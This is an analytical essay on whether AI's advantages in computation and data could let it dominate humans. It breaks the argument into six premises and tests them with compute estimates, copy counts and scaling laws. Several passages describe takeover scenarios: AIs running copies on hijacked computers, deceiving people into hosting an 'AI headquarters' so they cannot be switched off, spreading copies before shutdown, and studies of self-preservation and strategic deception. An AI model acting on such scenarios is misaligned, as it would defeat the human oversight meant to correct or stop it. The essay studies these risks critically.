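# Could AI's advantages in computation and data make it dominant over humans? The argument and its premises

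## The argument and the six premises it needs

One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from two advantages that AI systems may have over people. They can use far more computation, and they can learn from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. According to the argument, these advantages let AI systems outperform people, and systems that outperform people could gain power that people cannot take back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised forms of this worry, and experts still disagree about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, records that some experts find human extinction through AI plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

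A shorter form of the argument appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps. Four speakers used the chain labelled "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". In that chain, AI quickly reaches and passes human-level intelligence. A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control the AI, negotiate with it or contest it. The imbalance exposes them to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

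An AI could outperform people and still be under their control. A chess program can beat every living person at chess, but its owner can shut it down. Whether people would lose control depends on what the AI is better at, whether being better at those things brings power, whose purposes that power serves, and whether people can undo the result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks which empirical claims must hold for the empowerment of AI to lead to the disempowerment of humans.

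### Compute, data and the other basic terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the system has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the network examples (the data), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a leading model uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to plan a trip.

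Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, though the word can also refer to the chips themselves. For most of the past decade, developers made models more capable mainly by using more compute in training. More recently, they have also done so by using more at inference, where a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger training run or longer reasoning, and both can support the argument.

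A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that links a model's error to its size, data and compute. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each piece of data. A learner with poor sample efficiency can still outperform a more efficient one if it has enough data, so a comparison between people and machines has to consider both sample efficiency and the amount of data.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot gives a single answer. Developers build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and the ability to run code. The difference matters to the argument because a chatbot can affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

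### Where the argument comes from

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the possible advantages into four categories. "Digital minds" covers AI and uploads (hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers).

Hardware advantages come from having faster processors and more of them. Sotala noted that a mind even 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's access to its own code. It could make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one, test them all and delete the failures. Co-operative advantages include copying, shared goals and the transfer of skills from one mind to another. The last category, human handicaps, covers the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack and might exploit.

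Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. Sotala assumed that it would seize no more than 350,000 machines, which was, according to one study, the most that criminals had controlled at the time. The estimate also assumed that each machine was a hundred times faster than a 2012 personal computer and that a mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. The estimates that Sotala cites for running a mind range from about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second for an efficient AI to 10<sup>25</sup> for a detailed upload, and at 10<sup>18</sup> the same machines could not run even one copy.

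Sotala also acknowledged a limit on raw computation. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can be split among *n* processors, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When nine tenths of a task can be split, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. Extra processors can still make it feasible to solve a larger version of the problem in the same time. Sotala left open how far the advantages could be realised, since most of them require minds that are easy to modify.

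The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). A passage from the book, available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, lists ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. Memory sharing is the one closest to the data half of the argument. According to Bostrom, a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each copy had the information the others had just acquired, provided they all stored it in a standard format.

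AI's advantages over humans would make it dangerous only if further premises hold, which John Danaher (2013) set out in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His "Decisive Advantage Thesis" is the claim that future AI would have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans, and it forms part of a longer "doomsday" argument. According to that argument, doom is likely if an entity is vastly more powerful than humans and its goals contradict theirs. Any AI of greater than human intelligence would probably be vastly more powerful than humans and would probably have goals that contradict theirs, so doom would be likely. The thesis supports only the claim about power, but without that claim a hostile AI is no more alarming than a hostile person. Danaher found Sotala's list a reasonably strong case for the thesis but thought the link from the thesis to doom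 "a little sketchy", because the advantages also have to be of the right kind.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2020) gave a popular version of the argument in a speech at Davos in January 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. He proposed the equation B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans, that is, to predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions. Because the factors are multiplied, the ability is zero if any of them is zero. Harari used the equation to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack millions of people. The equation is a conjecture, since the speech contains examples but no measurements. The hackers in it are corporations and governments. Harari told the audience that the scenario was not a robot rebellion, and that AI far more primitive than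 a rebellion would need would be enough.

### The chain

Put together, these sources suggest six premises.

1. The compute premise: AI can apply far more computation than people can, and more computation keeps adding ability.
2. The data premise: AI can learn from far more data than people can and pool it across copies, and more data keeps adding ability.
3. The transfer premise: the added ability extends to the activities by which people win and hold power.
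4. The conversion premise: superior ability in those activities yields power over people, even over people who use AI themselves.
5. The independence premise: AI systems use that power against the direction of the people who run them, and enough of them act together.
6. The irreversibility premise: people cannot notice in time, or cannot withdraw the machines, data and access on which the AI depends.

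A good way to see what each premise contributes is to suppose it false and describe the world that follows. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, applies this method to an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper describes four ways one of these premises could fail.

If the compute premise fails, more chips add little, and AI stops improving somewhere short of overwhelming superiority. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this a "technical plateau". They doubt that it would be safe, since AI of roughly human-level intelligence might already be a threat. In that case, AI's superiority would have to come from copying and speed rather than from greater intelligence.

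If the data premise fails, an AI might reason very fast but know no more about the world than people do. The premise could fail because useful data runs out, or because what one copy learns doesn't transfer to the others. The compute and data premises can partly substitute for each other, because developers already use computation to generate artificial training data. Losing one of them would weaken the argument but might not defeat it.

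If AI's advantages do not transfer, it could prove theorems and design molecules beyond anyone's reach yet remain an ordinary negotiator, strategist or campaigner. Bostrom expects transfer because engineers could give a digital mind dedicated machinery for engineering, programming and business strategy, much as evolution gave people dedicated machinery for sight. That is a reason to think transfer is possible, but it does not show that more compute and data alone would produce the machinery.

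Philosophers distinguish power-to, the capacity to achieve things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. Domination is illegitimate power-over. The conversion premise is that AI's power-to would become power-over. If it is false, AI could be the best strategist and persuader in the world and still have no power over anyone. Sotala discusses a doubt about this premise raised by James Bach's argument that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala replied that organisations can add people but cannot make them think faster, that they grow less efficient with size, and that interest groups inside them hijack their goals. This reply works against organisations made only of humans, but an organisation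 that runs its own AI would share many of the AI's advantages, so the conversion premise has to cover that case too.

Suppose the premises up to conversion hold but independence fails. AI then does what its owners direct, and they would use its advantages to dominate other people. Harari feared this outcome, a "twenty-first-century Stalin" who could read every citizen's feelings.

Independence can also fail because AI systems do not act together. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, considers a world with many superhuman systems, some or all of which have goals that people do not share. If they coordinate little, perhaps none can take over, because the others would stop it. Dung compares them to humans, who have not yet caused an existential catastrophe because no individual is able to and large groups with that aim find it hard to organise. Bostrom's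 list includes a counterargument, the "copy clan", a group of identical programs that share one goal and so avoid the usual human quarrels. Danaher was not sure that it would be so simple, since self-interest may be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants do not co-operate perfectly. The disagreement is ultimately about whether future AI systems will be copies of one another or rivals from different makers.

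The direct evidence on independence is thin so far. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

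If only irreversibility fails, AI takes power against people's wishes, but they notice and take it back by cutting off the machines and revoking the access. Uuk and colleagues report a scale for such cases that combines severity with persistence. A deviation is mild and brief, a bounded loss of control is severe but people can end it, and a strict loss of control is severe and lasting. Only the strict kind fits the argument's conclusion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose a lower level without losing those above it. For example, a company might lose hold of an agent on its own network while the state could still cut the power to the building. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue, however, that the more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable the means of detecting and disabling it must be, and that people can make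 them only so reliable.

### Could dominate, and will dominate

Claiming that AI could dominate people is different from claiming that it will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who claims only that AI could defeat humanity "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal". Evidence of superhuman ability, however strong, supports this conditional claim but doesn't show that AI would be pointed toward that goal.

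The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly gives three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have sufficient capabilities, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm. The premises about compute, data, transfer and conversion concern capability, although conversion also depends on the society around the AI. Independence concerns propensity. Irreversibility depends heavily on deployment, because a system is harder to withdraw from a power grid or a bank than from a website.

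The chain does not fit passive loss of control well. Uuk and colleagues use this term for cases in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust until they can no longer follow what is happening. They distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. Harari also sketched the passive kind, with algorithms that decide on loans, jobs and interest rates for reasons that no human can grasp. No AI defies anybody in this scenario, so the independence premise is replaced by the claim that people will go on delegating after they have stopped understanding.

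### Dung's four-premise argument

Dung also makes one of the most explicit cases that AI will disempower humanity, meaning that humanity will permanently lose the ability to determine its own future. The argument has four substantive premises. First, by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. Second, if humanity can build such AI, it will. Third, if it does, some of that AI will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want. Fourth, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. A fifth premise, that AI that is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so will succeed by 2100, is true almost by definition, because Dung defines "capable" AI as AI that would succeed if it tried.

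That definition builds many assumptions into the opening premise. Compute and data appear only in the support for that premise, where Dung appeals to scaling laws and to the large number of copies that the chips used for training could run. Transfer and conversion are mostly implicit. Dung names research, military strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion as fields that bring power, then draws an analogy with how humans came to control other mammals through superior thinking, although those mammals had no AI of their own to help them. The word "permanently" covers irreversibility, and Dung gives it some support by suggesting that an AI on the internet could spread copies of itself before anyone switched it off.

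The independence premise corresponds to Dung's claims about misalignment and about trying, which Dung defends at length. Dung says much less about whether enough AI systems act together than the later commentary on rival systems does. The six-premise chain assumes that somebody builds and deploys the AI, but Dung argues for this step, citing commercial and military incentives and the number of actors who will eventually have the means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "cultural plateau" for the world in which this step fails because humanity bans the research.

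Spelling out more premises also changes how likely the conclusion looks. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as likely as all its premises being true together. If each of six premises has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 53 percent; at 80 percent each, it is 26 percent. Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities in this way to the steps of an earlier argument that Dung's resembles. The conclusion could be more likely than the premises together because, as Dung points out, any single argument misses other routes to the same outcome, such as people deliberately misusing AI.

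The premises are different kinds of claims, so no single type of evidence can settle all of them. Expert judgement is relevant to each, and the table lists the other types of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations comparing computers with brains; scaling studies |
| Data | Scaling studies; comparisons of sample efficiency |
| Transfer | Contests between AI and people; tests of long tasks |
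| Conversion | Conceptual and economic analysis; history |
| Independence | Incidents; laboratory tests of AI behaviour; conceptual analysis of AI goals |
| Irreversibility | Incidents; history; tests of whether people can detect and stop AI systems |

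## Calculations comparing computers with brains

The compute and data premises are partly claims about quantities, which arithmetic can test. Most of the calculations take only a few lines, but nobody knows some of the inputs to within a factor of a thousand, so a single assumption can change the answer completely.

### Parts and signals

Bostrom's list of advantages, which AI Impacts reproduces, gives figures for the hardware of each kind of mind.

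| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | About 200 times a second at most | About 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
| Largest size at which any two parts can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull and the body's energy | No limit until very high physical ones |
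| Working memory | Four or five items | Much larger, though not directly comparable |
| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | Roughly a hundred times more in a cheap smartphone |

Signal speed limits how large a system can be if a message must cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so a brain could not be much wider than that. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. Slow neurons also limit a brain to not much more than a hundred sequential steps per second. Brains compensate by doing many things at once, but by Amdahl's law that doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order.

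However, faster parts do not speed up thinking in proportion. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that each copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, produces 10 words a second. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 6 a second. A computer's parts switch ten million times faster than a brain's, but GPT-4 produces words less than twice as fast as a person thinks them, because a large model performs hundreds of billions of operations for each word. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected powerful future models to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even the top of that range is only a hundred-thousandth of the advantage in switching speed.

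### How much a brain computes

A better comparison is based on how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a whole brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One counts the signals between neurons and the arithmetic needed to imitate each, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Another scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, a third sets an upper limit using the brain's energy use, and the fourth estimates the requirement from how much the brain's parts communicate. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance. This estimate covers only hardware, so someone would still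 have to create the right software.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Carlsmith's figure a 30-year-old's brain has used about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 500 times as much. The ratio would be 50,000 at the low end of the 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> range and 5 at the high end, so the compute premise holds across the whole range when it compares one AI system with one person.

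AI does not clearly have more computing power than all people together. AI hardware is usually measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second at their peak. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate it would reach close to 50 million H100-equivalents, or 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second, by the end of 2026. That would match 100 million brains at Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, or a little over 1 percent of humanity. If a brain needs only 10<sup>13</sup>, the chips would exceed all living people combined, and if it needs 10<sup>17</sup>, they would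 match a million people.

Assuming Carlsmith's figure and the same rate of growth, the chips would reach humanity's total in four to five years. Growth may well be slower. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, and it doubts that leading developers can keep multiplying their compute unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

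But the total understates what computers can do in one place. The world's eight billion human brains use much of their computation for seeing and moving, and people can combine their thoughts only by speaking and writing. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, and its operators can use all of it on one problem.

Brains are much more energy-efficient than AI hardware. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which reports figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, gives 29.6 gigawatts for the world's AI data centres and 17.1 million H100-equivalents for their computing capacity. That is about 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networks, or about 40 times a brain's power for each brain's worth of peak computation.

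This hardly matters for a single copy, since 1.7 kilowatts costs about 17 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. But matching eight billion brains with 2025 hardware would take about 7 terawatts, roughly twice the electricity the world generates.

### Hinton's argument from copying

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, thinks the extra energy gives computers an advantage that brains can never have. His argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from the separation of software and hardware. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that the same program runs identically on any of them. This takes a lot of power, but it makes the program "immortal", because it survives the loss of any one machine.

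Brains do what Hinton calls mortal computation. A brain learns to exploit the peculiarities of its own cells, which saves energy, but its connection strengths would be useless in another brain. A person's knowledge therefore dies with them unless they teach it to someone else, which is slow. The teacher produces sentences, and the pupil adjusts their own connection strengths until they would produce similar sentences. A sentence contains about 100 bits of information, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks.

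Copies of a digital model can share what they learn faster than people can. Each copy processes different data and calculates how it would change its weights to learn from them. The copies then share these changes and all adopt the average, so each benefits from data that only the others saw. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". That is ten billion times the content of a sentence. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 1,600 years to convey as much.

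According to Hinton, this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he adds that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held far more knowledge, which suggests that they have a better way of getting knowledge into each connection.

The figure of "thousands of times" is about right for the quantity of language. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about four tokens to three words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A person who thought at 380 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 5 billion tokens in thirty years, so the models' training data was nearly 3,000 times larger. The comparison leaves out what people learn by seeing and doing, and it doesn't measure sample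 efficiency.

The trillion bits are a much worse measure. Suppose that one copy reads a million tokens, which is about 37,500 sentences of 20 words or, at 100 bits each, under 4 million bits of content. Its trillion-bit update cannot contain more information about the world than the text did. The copy could instead send the text to the others, which have the same weights and would calculate the same update from it. Sharing the update saves them that calculation. This is still a real advantage over people, who can share a book but must each read it to learn from it, but it is an advantage in computation more than in information.

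The averaging also happens only during training, when the "thousands of agents" are one model that reads its data in thousands of parallel portions. Developers normally fix the weights before they release a model, and Workday, a business software company, describes frozen weights as a constraint of standard systems. A copy that spends the day fixing one company's software therefore does not directly improve a copy working elsewhere. Copies can leave each other written notes, but then they are back to exchanging sentences. Developers can also train the next version on records of use, which pools the experience with a delay, whereas Bostrom imagined copies that synchronised every hour.

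Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while in use, would remove much of that delay. In October 2025, Epoch AI still treated this as hypothetical, writing that AI could pick up missing skills very quickly if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share the results. The data premise is therefore secure for training, but whether it holds for what AI systems learn in use depends on how far developers move away from fixed weights.

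Hinton moves from claims about faster learning to claims about control. According to Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, Hinton said in a lecture at Oxford that competition for resources would favour the most aggressive systems, and that history has few examples of a lesser intelligence escaping domination by a greater one. Those claims depend on the conversion and independence premises, and the ability to copy weights does not support them.

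### Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies

Copying could matter even if the copies learn nothing from one another, because whoever owns the weights can run many copies at once. Holden Karnofsky built an argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. Karnofsky set superintelligence aside and supposed that a company had trained an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He then asked how many copies the company could run on the computers it had used for training.

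- Training the AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.
- The same amount of computation therefore runs one copy for 10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years.

This is the source of Karnofsky's claim that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He considered it only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies with less computation.

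Both inputs are adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The figure for running the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The figure for training it is about ten times the compute Cotra expected to be available in 2036, Karnofsky's date for the scenario.

One criticism is that 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices. This objection has weakened as training compute has grown, which Epoch AI finds has happened at about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, training runs would reach 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP around 2030, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

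The cost of running the copies is a more serious problem. At its most expensive setting, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, cost about $3,000 per task. If the first human-level AI is as expensive to run, its owner could afford far fewer copies. The price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and at that rate a $3,000 task would cost about $18 two years later. But the owner of the first human-level system would have to wait for the price to fall, which would give competitors time to catch up.

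Critics also doubt that a company could find enough work for hundreds of millions of new workers. Products need prototypes, factories, trials and permits, and knowledge workers need somebody to divide up the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that coordination could hold back progress even after AI had automated AI research, because nobody knows how well millions of virtual researchers could divide their work and combine the results.

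### The same sum for today's models

The calculation can be redone for language models, and most of the unknowns drop out. Let *N* be the number of parameters (weights) that a model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. To generate a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2*N* FLOP. Training takes about 6*N* FLOP per token, because working out how to correct the weights takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The whole training run therefore takes 6*ND* FLOP, and the same computation would generate

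6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. If *D*, the number of training tokens, is 15 trillion, the training compute could generate 45 trillion tokens. A worker who thinks at 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 72 million tokens, so 45 trillion tokens equal 625,000 worker-years. If the training took 90 days, the same chips could run about 580,000 copies at once at that speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes a figure of the same order for GPT-4, about 300,000 copies in parallel.

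The result rests on these assumptions:

- Chips do as much useful arithmetic per second in inference as in training. They usually do less, and Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only 5 to 30 percent of their capacity.
- Training consists only of one pass through the data. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This increases training compute without increasing *D*, so the true count would be higher.
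- A token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought.
- A copy is able to do the job.

Karnofsky's figure is far larger, and the gap is wider than it looks because Karnofsky's copies work around the clock. Converted to continuous work, 625,000 worker-years come to about 143,000 years, some 2,200 times less than 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. The whole gap comes from the ratio of training compute to running compute. At 10 tokens a second, an AI that needs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second has about 5 trillion parameters, and its developer would have to train it on about 33 quadrillion tokens to use 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, again some 2,200 times more than 15 trillion. Karnofsky gets hundreds of millions of copies by assuming that this ratio will be very high for human-level AI.

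Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters per token. The compute used to train Grok 4 could run a model of that size for 12 million to 69 million worker-years, if chips were equally efficient at training and running models.

The number of workers is lower if each one reasons at length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take people. On these tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, compared with 36,000 for the worker in the calculation above. A larger fleet could run more workers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which would be about 6,900 trillion in a year.

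| Computation used | Tokens per hour of human work | Worker-years |
|---|---|---|
| One training run (45 trillion tokens) | 36,000 | 625,000 |
| One training run | 100,000 | 225,000 |
| One training run | 1 million | 22,500 |
| OpenAI's output for a year at the 2025 rate | 36,000 | 96 million |
| OpenAI's output for a year at the 2025 rate | 1 million | 3.5 million |

Epoch AI combined a low and a high exchange rate in much the same way and got a median of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computation by 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a brain, which gave only about 100,000. The results differ because GPT-5, at 10 tokens a second, needs between 170 and 1,000 times less computation than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. Either the model needs far less arithmetic than a brain to do the same work or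 it does far less work, and comparing amounts of computation cannot show which is true.

Fleets have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than raw arithmetic capacity, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. If OpenAI's fleet kept pace and its models needed no more computing capacity to run, 7 million digital workers would have become about 32 million. But the capacity figures are theoretical. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that when Epoch AI checked its index with the model Kimi K3, one of Nvidia's newest systems delivered about half of the calculated output.

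Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, expected one leading company to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. Together the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and each would finish a year's worth of human thinking in about a week, which no team of people could do.

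### Why a count is not a measure of ability or power

These conversions apply only to work that the models can do. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed states that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour only on tasks that models already solve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for employees. Running more copies helps when one attempt in a thousand succeeds and somebody can recognise the success, but it helps much less when every copy fails for the same reason, as identical copies tend to do.

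A large workforce doesn't by itself bring power over others either. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff and hasn't taken over any country. AI's digital workers are also divided among rival owners. OpenAI, for instance, used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Karnofsky wrote that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, but he had stipulated that the AIs would act together, which is part of the independence premise.

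Karnofsky accepted that people could try to switch off the servers, but argued that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to prevent it. They might recruit or deceive people into renting property for an "AI headquarters", where they could run machines out of reach and build up money and weapons. Three hundred million copies would have more chances to find a way than three hundred. The calculation includes no estimate of how good the AIs would be at this, or of how many people and other AI systems would be looking for them.

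## Measurements of what more computation and data buy

We can't infer from the number of copies of an AI how capable each copy is, or whether another hundredfold increase in compute would make it much more capable. Researchers study this by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and measuring how much their errors fall.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives each possible token a probability, and its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average error over a large body of text is the loss. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

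For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, provided that model size and data grew with it. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening, although Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero. On kinds of text that were not in the training data, the models' loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell just as steadily.

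Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times as much data. Many large models of the next two years were accordingly trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed, using more than 400 models trained at DeepMind, that developers should instead increase size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this rule, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and beat it on a large range of tests.

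Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their measurements in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup>

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- *A*/*N*<sup>a</sup> is the extra error due to the model's limited size. *A* sets how large this error is, and the exponent *a* sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
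- *B*/*D*<sup>b</sup> is the extra error due to limited data, and *B* and *b* work in the same way.

The last two terms together are the reducible error. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that these constants fit those points badly. Rounding had distorted one exponent, and the original fitting program had stopped too early. The re-estimated constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658.

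Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and increases both the parameters (*N*) and the training tokens (*D*) tenfold, to 700 billion and 14 trillion. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so it rises a hundredfold, from 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Ten times each, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, 2024 constants | Ten times each, 2024 constants |
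|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (*E*) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Error from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible error with the 2022 constants and cuts it to 44 percent of its earlier value with the 2024 constants. These reductions are fairly close, but the 2024 re-estimate has a higher error floor, which leaves Chinchilla with only about two thirds as much reducible error as the 2022 version. With either set of constants, halving the reducible error again takes roughly another hundredfold increase, so removing three quarters of it takes nearly 10,000 times the compute.

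### From lower error to greater ability

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent. At 1.81 the probability is about 16 percent, and at the floor of 1.69 it would be 18 percent. The increase from 14 to 16 percent looks small for a hundred times the compute.

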